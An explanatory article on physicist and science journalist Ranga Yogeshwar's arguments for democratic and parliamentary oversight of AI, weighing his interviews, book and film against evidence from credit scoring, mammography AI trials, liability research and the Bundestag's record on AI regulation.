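# Ranga Yogeshwar's call for democratic oversight and political regulation of AI

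## Who is Ranga Yogeshwar, and how did he come to argue about AI and politics?

Ranga Yogeshwar, born in Luxembourg in 1959, is a physicist and one of the best-known science journalists in Germany. He spent 25 years explaining research on one television programme. Over the past decade he has also argued in public about artificial intelligence (AI). AI refers to computer systems that do tasks that seem to need human intelligence, today mostly by learning from data.

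Yogeshwar argues that companies and engineers should not decide alone how AI and other digital technology develop, because the consequences affect people who were not consulted. He says parliaments and citizens must have a say, including through laws, while the technology is still being developed.

Yogeshwar has made this case in interviews, talks, a popular book and a television film. He offers a direction and some examples but mostly does not specify which authority should hold which powers, because none of these works is a policy programme or a draft law. Companies published or sponsored some of the interviews.

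### From particle physics to television

Yogeshwar earned his physics degree at RWTH Aachen University. A CV from Deutsche Telekom lists experimental particle physics and astrophysics as his main subjects. He held research posts at the Swiss Institute for Nuclear Research, at the particle physics laboratory CERN in Geneva and at the Jülich research centre near Aachen. He turned to journalism in 1983 and became a science editor in 1987 at Westdeutscher Rundfunk (WDR), the public broadcaster in Cologne, where he later ran the science department.

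Yogeshwar presented WDR's science programme Quarks, called Quarks & Co for most of that time, from 1993 to 2018. *Ranga Yogeshwar*, a profile by the Australian broadcaster SBS German, describes him as the programme's face and voice. He has worked independently since 2008, according to a profile of the same name by the Berlin science foundation Falling Walls. In 2011 he won the German Television Award for his reporting on the Fukushima nuclear accident.

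Yogeshwar comes to AI as a physicist who reports on other people's research. He does not build AI systems, and he is neither a lawyer nor a politician. His reporting gives him a wide view and long practice in asking experts how their work will affect other people. It also means his technical remarks need the same checking as any journalist's.

### Neural networks, and programs that nobody writes by hand

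Yogeshwar's earliest step toward AI, by his own account, came in the early 1990s at an advisory board meeting at the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. The board was discussing future technologies, and he recalled raising the subject of neural networks. He described the meeting in *We Will Start to Organize our Everyday Lives More Effectively Using AI* (2024), an interview in NIM Insights, the magazine of a market research institute. A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units, and it learns by changing the strength of the connections.

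He gave this account some thirty years after the meeting, so it is better evidence of how he sees his own path than of what the ministry heard. The example he remembered from that period was NETtalk, a well-known neural network from the 1980s that learned to read English text aloud. He said it babbled like a small child at first and then spoke more and more clearly.

NETtalk also illustrates how machine learning differs from ordinary programming. Suppose a computer has to pronounce the letter c. A programmer would write a rule that c makes an s sound before e, i or y, and a k sound otherwise. This works for "city" and "cat" but fails for "cello" and "soccer", so the programmer adds exceptions, and soon exceptions to the exceptions. The result is an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows, and a person has written every step.

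In machine learning, the programmer supplies a long list of words with their correct sounds instead of writing a rule for c. The network produces a sound, and a training procedure compares it with the right answer and slightly adjusts the connection strengths to bring the next attempt closer. After many rounds, the network gets most words right, including many that were not on the list. What it has learned is spread across thousands of connection strengths, and no single one contains the rule for c.

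DRG's 2019 interview with Yogeshwar is titled *Die Daten sind das Programm* ("The data are the program"). A learned system still involves algorithms, such as the training procedure, but its behaviour depends on the examples it was trained on and can't be worked out by reading the code. This matters when such systems judge people. A customer who is refused a loan can ask the bank which rule led to the refusal, but if the bank relies on a learned system, there may be no short rule to give. Yogeshwar often uses "algorithm" loosely, for systems that help make decisions about people.

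In the NIM interview, he named 2017 as his real wake-up call. *Attention Is All You Need*, published that year, introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. He added that the machine had written the paper's abstract. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the paper presents a system for translating and parsing sentences, and nothing in it suggests that the system wrote any of the text.

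### The 2017 book

His first long statement on these matters, *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* ("Next exit: future"; Yogeshwar, 2017), appeared in the same year. The book sets out to describe a present that digital technology keeps making obsolete. Its eleven thematic chapters range from nuclear power, under the heading "wrong turnings", to migration, fear, education, the media and genetic engineering. Two chapters deal directly with the digital world. One covers autonomous machines and the question of whether people program computers or computers program people. The other covers privacy and closes with a piece on "what we must fight for now".

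Anja Hauck, who reviewed the book for a physics magazine, pointed out that it gives no overview of current research. Yogeshwar picks topics and builds them around stories and his own experiences. He once gave outsiders access to everything on his phone for a day, including his location, conversations and pictures, and found it disturbing. Hauck judged him sceptical about technology but not pessimistic. The stories make his worries clear, but they are limited as evidence for a political argument, since one unsettling day cannot show how common or how harmful surveillance is.

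Yogeshwar begins the introduction with public unease, citing one international survey in which four percent of Germans expected life to get better and another, from 2015, in which 57 percent of Germans found the pace of new business ideas and products too high. He then says that algorithms increasingly shape how people behave and could even endanger democracy. He writes that society urgently needs to rethink and change its course in some areas. Yet he ends the introduction optimistically, because people can now change their world directly, while earlier generations had to wait decades for anything new.

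In the opening chapter, Yogeshwar bases much of his reasoning on how fast new technology now spreads. Berlin got its first electric street lamps in 1882, but thirty years later only 3.5 percent of the city's homes were connected to the grid. By his figures, the telephone took 75 years to reach 100 million users, the mobile phone 16, Facebook 4.4 and the game Candy Crush Saga 1.3. He argues that people once had time to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a new technology before it reached them, but that they no longer do, and that old rules lose their force before any public discussion has taken place.

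The comparison exaggerates somewhat, because Candy Crush could spread quickly over existing phones and networks, while electricity needed a cable into every building. Its political point still holds, because a service that spreads in two years can be everywhere before a parliament has finished a law.

In the part of the chapter on the digital revolution, Yogeshwar goes back to the pendulum clock. People who had spoken of dusk or nightfall began to use hours and minutes, and to organize work, trade and travel by the clock. He takes this as an early case of digitalization, which he defines as the transfer of reality into the world of numbers. The word usually means the spread of computers, networks and data into work, government and daily life. His definition is more philosophical, and it explains why he sees more in the subject than faster machines, since people can compare, predict and put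 a price on something once it has become a number.

His example is the insurer Generali, which had announced that it would record customers' fitness, diet and lifestyle through an app and give discounts to those who took part. He concedes that the logic is easy to follow, since healthy people cost an insurer less. But when enough customers accept, he argues, those who keep their data private pay more, and a free choice slowly turns into pressure to optimise oneself.

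German law prevents the full version of this for most people. Statutory health insurers, which cover roughly nine in ten residents, set contributions by income, although they may pay bonuses for healthy behaviour. The case therefore supports his wider argument better than his gloomy forecast, because whether the slide happens depends a good deal on legislation.

Yogeshwar draws his political conclusion near the end of the sample cases, after a comparison with India, where he sees new things exist alongside old ones without replacing them. In industrial countries, he writes, people justify each step of modernisation by economic necessity and the fear of falling behind. Decisions then seem to have no alternative, and society gradually loses democratic control.

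Yogeshwar's examples of experts who misjudged their own field, in the same chapter, raise a difficulty for his argument. Ken Olsen, founder of the computer maker DEC, said in 1977 that nobody had a reason to want a computer at home. Exporters of natural ice held on to their trade as refrigeration arrived, and Kodak made the same mistake with film. If insiders misjudge the future this badly, members of parliament will hardly do better, and rules they write early may fit a technology that never arrives. The case for democratic control still stands, but this difficulty favours rules that a parliament can revise over rules meant to last for decades.

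### What he said between 2018 and 2026

In 2018 Yogeshwar took the book to re:publica, a large Berlin conference on digital society. The organisers' announcement, *#rp18 Speaker*, said he would call for progress "in a more reflective manner" and linked this call to his late friend Frank Schirrmacher, a publisher of the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, to whom he had dedicated the book. It also introduced him as a co-founder of an initiative called "Anyone can programme".

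That October, he told the Spanish newspaper El País that people are innovating in AI without being able to understand the systems they create or the consequences these may have (Carbajosa, 2018). Four months later, he called for society to debate technical progress almost as it happens. This demand is also the title of his interview with a computer science journal, *Wir müssen fast synchron zur technischen Entwicklung eine Debatte haben* (Yogeshwar and Pagel, 2019). Such a debate would not require lawmakers to foresee the future, which partly addresses the difficulty with failed forecasts.

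Later in 2019, he gave the opening keynote on AI at the German radiologists' congress. In the accompanying interview with DRG, the radiologists' society, he imagined a case in which a system finds a malignant tumour and an experienced doctor concludes the opposite. He asked who decides, and who bears responsibility if the decision turns out wrong. He said that people would have to negotiate this very clearly and that self-driving cars raise the same problem, but he did not propose an answer. He also thought machines were still far from replacing doctors.

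That same year, he and the journalist Tilman Wolff made a 45-minute film for the public broadcasting network ARD, *Der große Umbruch* ("The great upheaval"). *Generation Algorithm* (2019), the listing from the distributor Autentic, describes visits to leading AI experts around the world. According to DW, Germany's international broadcaster, the two men ask in another part when society should step in and set limits.

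By the time NIM interviewed Yogeshwar in 2024, chatbots had made AI a familiar subject. He had just spoken at the institute's marketing conference, and much of the interview is about shopping assistants and the future of Google's business. It was only when the interviewer asked about dangers that he turned to guardrails, the European Union's AI Act and the need for people to keep the power to switch AI off.

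In September 2026 he spoke at the DigitalXchange conference, at the university of applied sciences in Gummersbach, east of Cologne. He explained there why people cannot avoid AI, according to *„DigitalXchange“-Konferenz* (Weitzdoerfer, 2026). That remark is about how far the technology reaches and does not amount to a position on regulation.

### Reflective progress

Yogeshwar warns about AI but does not oppose it. He calls his position "reflective progress", which means trying new technology openly while thinking about its consequences. He was already using the phrase in the introduction to the 2017 book, where he calls such progress a great opportunity. He explained it most directly to NIM Insights: "Be open to new things, but use your brain to reflect!"

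He means the first half seriously. He complained in that interview that many people who talk about AI have no idea of it and dismiss it. His reply to them is "Try it!", because people can only learn where a system works well and where it doesn't by using it. For example, he said, the owner of a heating system with a faulty pump can photograph the pump and ask an AI what might be wrong. He also spoke warmly of a new antibiotic that scientists had developed with the help of AI, and of software that could coordinate a household's solar panels, heat pump and car charger.

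The phrase is clear enough as a guide for one person, but less so for a country. A user who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but nobody can try out a credit scoring system or an automated weapon and then opt out for everyone else. In those cases somebody has to reflect on behalf of others and have the authority to act on it, which is why his advice to users needs his call for political regulation.

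In his most recent documented statement, Yogeshwar leaned towards restraint. He was speaking on a podcast recorded before an audience in Düsseldorf, in cooperation with the energy supplier LichtBlick, and released on 20 October, which Lebedjew (2026) presented in *Wie verändert Innovation unsere Gesellschaft, Ranga Yogeshwar?* He said that AI is currently "stealing the processes" from people, whether they write or make music, and that in some places society must say stop. Society, he argued, should ask what really helps and what it can do without, rather than celebrate every innovation as progress.

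Yogeshwar's worry predates chatbots. The first story in the 2017 book is about a broken coffee machine. While it is away for repair, he makes coffee with a paper filter and notices that he is taking part in the process again instead of just pressing a button. In Düsseldorf he applied the same thought to writing and music, and in a conversation that covered climate protection as well as AI, he called culture "the real task, the key". Laws can set conditions for products but have much less influence over whether people keep writing for themselves, and for that part of his concern Yogeshwar looks to a change in values.

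## Why does he say AI cannot be left to companies and engineers?

In interviews from the late 2010s to 2024, Yogeshwar says that algorithms judge people by correlation, that developers do not understand the algorithms they make, that they often know little about the field they are changing, and that a few firms dominate the market. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and not all of them are arguments for regulation by parliament.

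### Correlation and cause

Yogeshwar's most philosophical reason comes from Deutsche Telekom's *Video-interview with Ranga Yogeshwar*. The undated interview probably predates 2020, because it treats the online lender Kreditech as an active business, and Kreditech went bankrupt that year under a new name. Yogeshwar starts from the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that put reason ahead of tradition. Its basic idea, he says, is cause and effect, and the legal system depends on it because a court has to establish who did something and why.

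Mathematical models rely on correlations, in which two things tend to occur together whether or not one causes the other. Suppose a lender's data show that people who apply at three in the morning default more often. Applying at that hour doesn't cause anyone to default, but a model will use it because it improves the forecast. A rejected applicant has little to contest, since she did apply at that hour and nobody accuses her of anything. Yogeshwar's example is Kreditech, which he says assessed borrowers from their social networks and emails. A software developer told him about such refusals: "we don't know the reason, either."

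He adds that prediction lets police, who used to act after a crime, act on the probability of one, and lets doctors treat a risk before there is an illness. If people have to accept these predictions without being able to examine them, he argues, algorithms become a kind of fate, and modern technology brings back the outlook of the Middle Ages.

Much of this is older than AI. Insurers charged young drivers more long before machine learning, because young drivers as a group have more accidents. Courts also accept DNA matches, whose weight is a matter of probability, but a match helps to establish what one person did. Yogeshwar's objection applies to risk scores, which describe how similar people behaved. Some courts have allowed these too. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, even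 though its manufacturer kept the formula secret. The court required that the score not decide the sentence.

Yogeshwar's claim that individuals have "no chance of determining what is right or wrong" is fair for a single loan applicant, but not for an auditor with access to the system and its records. The auditor can rerun a program's decision with only the applicant's name changed. Nobody can do this with a human loan officer, whose judgment is also opaque because the reason the officer gives may not be the real one. Companies rarely have a reason to give auditors this access unless a law makes them.

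### Systems that their makers do not understand

In the El País interview of October 2018, Yogeshwar told Carbajosa that people market AI systems without knowing whether they are stable or biased, because nobody knows what happens in the deeper layers of a neural network. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, which he attributed to too few pictures of them in the training data. He also mentioned COMPAS, whose scores were biased against Black prisoners, and said personnel managers had told him about software that judged applicants' optimism by their choice of words. He said errors are tolerable in some applications, but nobody should go to jail because of an algorithm's decision.

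He expected societies to adopt rules against using technologies they do not fully understand. Taken literally, such rules would forbid a great deal. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years because they had evidence that it relieved pain, before anyone worked out how.

A duty to test AI would be more workable than a duty to understand it, and medicine offers an example of what happens without a duty to test. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alarms were false. Doctors had not noticed because each saw one patient at a time. The researchers did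 not need to understand the program's inner workings to discover this.

Yogeshwar told El País he would never tire of saying that data are a problem. Another case in Sánchez's review suggests that the problem is broader and includes the choice of what a program predicts. A commercial program that picked patients for extra care used their past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the program picked too few of them. Even perfectly accurate cost data would have produced an unfair result, because somebody had chosen the wrong thing to predict. When researchers replaced cost with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the proportion of Black patients picked for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

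This makes one of Yogeshwar's later remarks hard to defend. "In principle, AI is a neutral system," he told NIM Insights in 2024, before warning that it could fall into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The remark can be reconciled with his earlier warnings if the general method is neutral, as arithmetic is, while every trained system reflects its makers' choices. But the patient-selection program did harm even though the people using it meant well. If misuse were the whole problem, criminal law and better security would deal with it, and the public would have little claim to a say in how companies build AI. His case for democratic oversight therefore depends on his earlier view that AI systems are not neutral.

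### The examples in the 2019 film

Yogeshwar raised these concerns in a 2019 television film. Its examples include programs that detect cancer or Parkinson's disease, and others that decide who gets a loan, who is an insurance risk and how good an employee is, according to DW's page for the English version, *The great leap forward* (2019). DW calls it "a huge problem" that humans can no longer follow how algorithms reach their decisions.

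These examples support his case well, because borrowers, policyholders and employees usually cannot negotiate over the software that assesses them. Rongcheng, a city on China's east coast, is a weaker example. DW describes the city as already monitoring and assessing its citizens with an AI-supported "social credit system", but researchers on China have generally found the scheme less automated, with officials adding and deducting points according to a list. More importantly, a city government runs the scheme, so it mainly shows what public authorities can do when voters and independent courts cannot stop them, rather than what happens when companies decide alone. Political control does not protect people by itself, so Yogeshwar's argument depends heavily on his demand that the control be democratic.

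### When the system finds a tumour and the doctor does not

In a 2019 interview with the Deutsche Röntgengesellschaft (DRG), the radiologists' society, Yogeshwar said that most radiologists do not understand the technology in detail, while the people who build it often have no medical training or contact with patients. *Eröffnungsveranstaltung mit Ranga Yogeshwar* (2019), the society's notice about his keynote, reports his advice that radiologists should take an active part and not leave the field to venture capitalists and software engineers. This advice is addressed to the profession and does not mention parliament.

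In Germany's mammography screening, which X-rays healthy women to find breast cancer early, two radiologists read each set of images independently. The interviewer asked Yogeshwar what would happen if AI replaced one of them. He answered by citing the dispute over the tumour, and also raised the reverse case, in which the machine's prediction turns out to be wrong.

At the time this was largely a thought experiment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, have since reported on about 462,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Their PRAIM study ran from July 2021 to February 2023 and used software from the Berlin company Vara. The software tags clearly harmless examinations as normal. For highly suspicious ones, it waits until the radiologist has read the images unaided. If the radiologist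 finds nothing, the software shows an alert marking the suspicious region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment. They did not call back more women for further tests. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted them because radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the software, and some used it for the easy cases and then switched back to their usual program. This adjustment is less reliable than assigning women at random. The paper also lists Vara as an author affiliation.

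The alert creates almost exactly the conflict Yogeshwar describes. It appeared in 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had judged harmless. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected it in the other 1,156, and the study could not yet show how often they were right because that requires two to three years of follow-up.

PRAIM also qualifies his remark about medical laypeople, since radiologists marked up more than 200,000 images to train the software. But he had a point about practical knowledge. Radiologists switched programs partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once, which other viewers could already do.

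The Swedish trial MASAI provides firmer evidence because it assigned women at random. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of the same product with Norwegian data. For most women, the trial therefore tested something close to what the DRG interviewer suggested. Sánchez reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

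Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) then reported the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Among the 105,934 women in the trial, they counted interval cancers, which are discovered between screening rounds after a screening that did not find them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was at most 20 percent worse, but the difference is too uncertain to show that it was better. False alarms were equally rare in both groups.

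MASAI measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the discovery of tumours that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis matters because more than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were early growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which never become dangerous.

The trial complicates the contrast between correlation and cause, because the software works by correlation but random assignment lets researchers conclude that the new way of reading caused the higher detection rate. A health service can decide whether to adopt a tool if it knows how the tool affects patients, even if it doesn't know how the tool reaches each result. But an individual woman still gets no explanation of her own result.

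Neither study settles who is responsible for an error, and Eisemann and colleagues list the legal implications among the open questions. The doctor is the obvious candidate, having the final decision in PRAIM, but doctors do not always judge independently. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, so the results show that doctors can be misled but not how often this happens in practice. Vara reduces this risk by showing its alert only after the doctor's own reading.

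Liability may increase the pressure on doctors to agree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was used, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. In a later experiment, covered in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the share who blamed the radiologist fell from 75 to 53 percent if the radiologist had read the scan twice. German judges decide such cases without a jury, so these percentages do not apply in Germany. Doctors there could still face the same incentive, because a doctor who expects blame for overruling the AI will tend to defer to it even when it is wrong, which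 leaves human review with little value.

A patient cannot sue a machine but may be able to sue its manufacturer. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Doctors and manufacturers can still blame each other, and Yogeshwar's demand that people negotiate responsibility "very clearly" has been only partly met.

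### A few dominant firms

In the 2024 interview, Yogeshwar said that a few companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, dominate the AI market. He believed that dependence on them was gradually ending. He pointed to the American debate about breaking up Google and imagined neutral providers entering the market. Yet in his next answer he said that only the biggest technology companies can afford to train large language models, and that none of them are in Europe. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since high training costs keep new providers out.

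He had already told El País in 2018 that people might realise within a few years that companies like Google and Amazon were too big and needed splitting up. He gained some grounds for this view in August 2024, when the US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The Justice Department later asked Mehta to make the company sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused in September 2025, but he prohibited exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Another federal judge had ruled in April 2025 that Google also held illegal monopolies in advertising technology.

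Yogeshwar was right that Google would come under pressure, but the era of the tech giants has not ended. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies offer the best models that anyone can download, which gives users an alternative, but not the neutral provider he had in mind.

Market power supports his case in one respect, because customers cannot discipline a company by leaving if they have no alternative. But the usual remedy for market power is competition law, and breaking up a company would leave two boards making the same decisions in private. Competition between them might also make those decisions more rushed.

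### Why parliaments?

Even if companies should not decide alone, parliaments need not decide instead. In mammography, other bodies already deal with such questions. A German medical guideline, quoted by the health professionals' portal DocCheck, accepts that AI can improve the accuracy of human reading and could reduce the workload of double reading. In April 2026, Germany's Federal Joint Committee, in which doctors, hospitals and health insurers decide what statutory insurance covers, opened a review of the screening programme's lower age limit and other changes, according to its *Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Einleitung des Bewertungsverfahrens* (2026). That review is not about AI, but it shows how Germany usually settles such questions. Members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the federal parliament, would have little to add on whether an examination with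 a score of 9 needs a second reader.

Technical settings also change too often for legislators to set them by statute, but legislators can require someone to keep checking them. When British screening services ran Google's mammography software on live cases at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

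The alternatives to parliament also depend on legislation. The Joint Committee acts under Germany's Social Code and opened its review because of an amended government ordinance. Courts also rely on laws. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The European Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to the personal data. This is close to what Yogeshwar found missing at Kreditech, and the judges could grant it because European legislators had already written a right to such information into data protection law.

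Professional bodies also have their own interests. If AI cuts reading work by 44 percent, a health service can screen more women, employ fewer radiologists or lower its costs. Radiologists know the most about the images, but their jobs are at stake, and patients and contributors live with the result. Yogeshwar's reasons make a good case for elected representatives to decide such questions, as well as who must test a system and who pays when it fails, but they do not show that parliament should direct how engineers build it.

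## What does he say is wrong with politics, and what should parliaments and citizens do?

Yogeshwar blames politics as well as companies. He says that parliaments and governments move too slowly and that most politicians do not understand what is happening. He wants citizens to take an active part in a public debate that keeps pace with the technology. He describes the problem in much more detail than the remedy.

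### Slow structures and ignorant politicians

Yogeshwar's complaint about slowness comes from Deutsche Telekom's *Ranga Yogeshwar on the Internet as the midwife of a democratic world*, a short, undated video interview. The interview probably dates from about 2016, because the accompanying overview page, *Digitization*, lists the Digital Manifesto among the most recent developments, and nine European academics published that manifesto in German in late 2015.

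"Politics is simply too sluggish, and our structures are too slow," he says, and in some cases "we simply lack the necessary authority". Companies go ahead, and the change is already made before anyone has asked whether people want it and what will follow.

The English text compares this to a race between a tortoise and a hare, which is confusing because the slow tortoise wins that race. Yogeshwar was almost certainly thinking of the German tale of the hare and the hedgehog. The hedgehog posts his lookalike wife at the far end of the field, so however fast the hare runs, a hedgehog is already there. If the hare stands for politics, moving faster will not help it much.

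In October 2018 he was harsher. He told Carbajosa that politics could do a great deal, but that European and German politics had done very little. He called most politicians literally ignorant, citing his own conversations with them. He said that when he explained to them that Amazon's monopoly would change the look of cities and that bookshops would disappear, they had not even thought about it.

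Bookshops are a poor example. Legislators had considered this problem well before he raised it. Since 2002, a federal law has required every seller in Germany, including Amazon, to charge the publisher's fixed price for new books. Amazon therefore cannot undercut bookshops, which still sell more books than online retailers do.

His more serious criticism in that interview is that elites fail to explain what is changing and that people feel they live in a democracy in which they cannot take part. Some then become afraid of innovation and turn to populists, he said. If he is right, citizens need a say even where experts would decide well without them.

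### Deciding first, then debating continuously

In *We need to change*, an April 2018 interview for the car parts maker Schaeffler, Dohnke (2018) asked Yogeshwar how anyone can set a course for an unknown future. He replied that people can still define goals: "Above all, we have to decide what we really want." Only then should they consider which technologies might help. In 2024 he advised trying AI and learning from using it, which reverses that order. A household risks little by trying first, but a public authority that buys a system before deciding what it is for may be stuck with it for years.

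Dohnke also asked whether laws could bring about such a change. "To some extent, they could," Yogeshwar said, citing the catalytic converter, which he said California had introduced by legislation in 1968. That date is too early, since carmakers fitted converters widely from the 1975 models onward, mainly to meet limits the US Congress set in 1970.

The real history suits his argument better. Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants by about 90 percent, although nobody yet had a proven way to do this in a mass-produced car, and let them work out how. The politicians had to know what result they wanted, but they didn't need to know the chemistry. A parliament could regulate some AI systems in the same way, for example by capping the share of sepsis cases that a hospital's warning program may miss. Fairness and manipulation would be harder to regulate like this, because no instrument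 measures them as reliably as a probe in an exhaust pipe measures carbon monoxide.

Yogeshwar's own reservation was that the converter improved individual cars but did nothing for traffic. He also said digital technology had done more than legislation to spread car sharing.

He made two fairly specific demands that year. He told Dohnke that a network with so much influence on society "should disclose its algorithms". He later remarked that the data are the program, which implies that disclosing the algorithms would reveal little unless the company also disclosed its data. He also showed Carbajosa a machine that books a hairdresser's appointment by phone while passing for a human. He then called this immoral and said that such machines should introduce themselves as AI assistants. This is about as close as he comes to drafting a rule, and the EU's AI Act now contains a similar one.

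For everything else, he suggested that society may need an ethical process that continually questions and adapts its answers, because nobody can anticipate what technology will change. He told El País that ethics changes too, and that fifty years earlier people had accepted that parents hit their children. In the 2019 interview by Yogeshwar and Pagel, he reduced this to one demand, an almost synchronous debate. The interview appeared in the journal of Germany's professional society for computer scientists, so he was addressing people who build these systems.

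He is vague about who should hold this debate. He told Telekom that it was "an overall dialog" involving both individuals and politics. He told Dohnke that shaping the future was a task for everybody, too large for any one company or country, and El País that progress should come out of society's reflection. In these three interviews, he doesn't say who would convene the debate, how participants would be chosen, when it would lead to a decision, or what should happen when people want different things. DW's *AI applications in journalism*, a page of video interviews with him, lists one called "Legislation as key tool of democracy". The title fits his view that politics should shape innovation, but it doesn't specify any laws.

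The lack of a decision is a practical weakness, because a debate can go on for years without producing a rule. In *Risiken und Regulierung von KI*, Kilg (2026) remarked in September that the outcry for regulation had suddenly grown loud, although people have long discussed the dangers of uncontrolled systems. Later that month, in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) complained that the AI industry had warned about its own products for years and hardly anything had improved. He partly blames technology companies, which set the terms of the debate. Yogeshwar had seen a related problem in 2018, when he told El País that the media now compete for attention instead of ideas. Most citizens would follow his debate through those same media.

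### What the Bundestag did

German members of parliament were better prepared than "literally ignorant" suggests. The Bundestag's committee on digital affairs held an expert session on AI on 22 March 2017, nineteen months before the El País interview. The committee's first question was how AI, machine learning and deep learning differ, a basic but sensible place to start, and Park (2017) answered it in writing in *Schriftlichte Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“*. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that examines automated decisions, had already given the committee advice much like Yogeshwar's when it wrote that society should discuss robots that people treat as friends, in order to start "a debate and reflection".

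In June 2018 the Bundestag set up a study commission on AI, with 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. It began work that September, a few weeks before Yogeshwar said that German politics had done very little. Its report, published in autumn 2020, runs to about 800 pages and covers business, the state, health, work, mobility and the media. Little in Germany has come closer to the debate he asked for. But the commission's working groups met in private, so few citizens could follow them, and its recommendations were not binding.

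OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after that report. Eleven months later, on 13 October 2023, the Bundestag discussed the planned EU law for just under 70 minutes, according to its *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). The conservative CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD, both then in opposition, had each submitted a motion. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU warned that start-ups lacked the legal departments to handle so much bureaucracy. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD expected an overcomplicated law to benefit only China and the United States. Petra Sitte of the left-wing party Die Linke objected to loopholes for large technology companies, and said ChatGPT had given false answers about the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria. The governing parties defended the draft's approach of basing duties on risk. The Bundestag then sent both motions to committee.

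The length of a plenary debate, here only seventy minutes, is a poor measure of a parliament's work, because members mostly use it to present positions they have reached elsewhere. A remark from the debate is better evidence of their foresight, because it showed that years of preparation had missed the most important development. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, of the liberal FDP, told the CDU/CSU that the AI strategies it had helped write while in government had not even mentioned generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

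The Bundestag also had little power over the text. EU governments and the European Parliament were negotiating it and reached agreement that December, while the Bundestag could only tell the German government what to ask for. Yogeshwar's brief remark about a lack of authority therefore describes the Bundestag's position better than his complaint about ignorance.

He was also right that politics is slow, and some politicians agreed. Volker Wissing, the FDP politician who was digital minister until 2025, said in the interview *KI-Systeme dürfen uns nicht manipulieren, sie müssen uns unterstützen* that European rules for AI must not take years again. The AI Act took more than three years from the first draft to its entry into force. Better debate would not have prevented the next delay, in Germany. The country missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming the authorities that would enforce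 the Act because its governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024, as Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains.

The next government created a federal ministry for digital affairs and the modernisation of the state in May 2025. Its minister, Karsten Wildberger, trained as a physicist and used to run the parent company of two electronics chains, so he is unlikely to lack technical knowledge. A ministry can speed up decisions, but creating one did not settle what those decisions should achieve. The government's digital summit in November 2026 focused mainly on how far Germany lags behind in AI, while the communication researcher Christoph Neuberger warned of the risks to democracy, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Digitalgipfel in Berlin* (2026). Yogeshwar shares both worries. He told El País that Europe was going to die in the race for AI innovation,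 and in the same interview he called for more reflection. He did not say whether innovation or reflection should take priority when the two conflict.

The state also uses AI itself. In *KI in der Politik*, Spielkamp (2026) argues that analysing the risks of replacing people with machines is more important than outrage about politicians who use AI. Members of Die Linke had attempted something like this analysis in March in a motion to the Bundestag, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026). They called for a public register of all AI applications in the federal administration, including their risk assessments, a ban on software that monitors and rates employees, and more staff for the agency that is to enforce the AI Act in Germany. Their main legal argument, that a court can review an official decision only if it can follow the reasons,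 is close to Yogeshwar's point about cause and effect. In the advance print, the demand on partly autonomous decisions is missing its verb, so readers cannot tell whether the government should ban such uses or only limit them.

The motion was never likely to pass, because Die Linke holds about a tenth of the seats, the governing parties have a majority, and the Bundestag hardly ever adopts an opposition motion. Even if adopted, it would only have called on the government to act.

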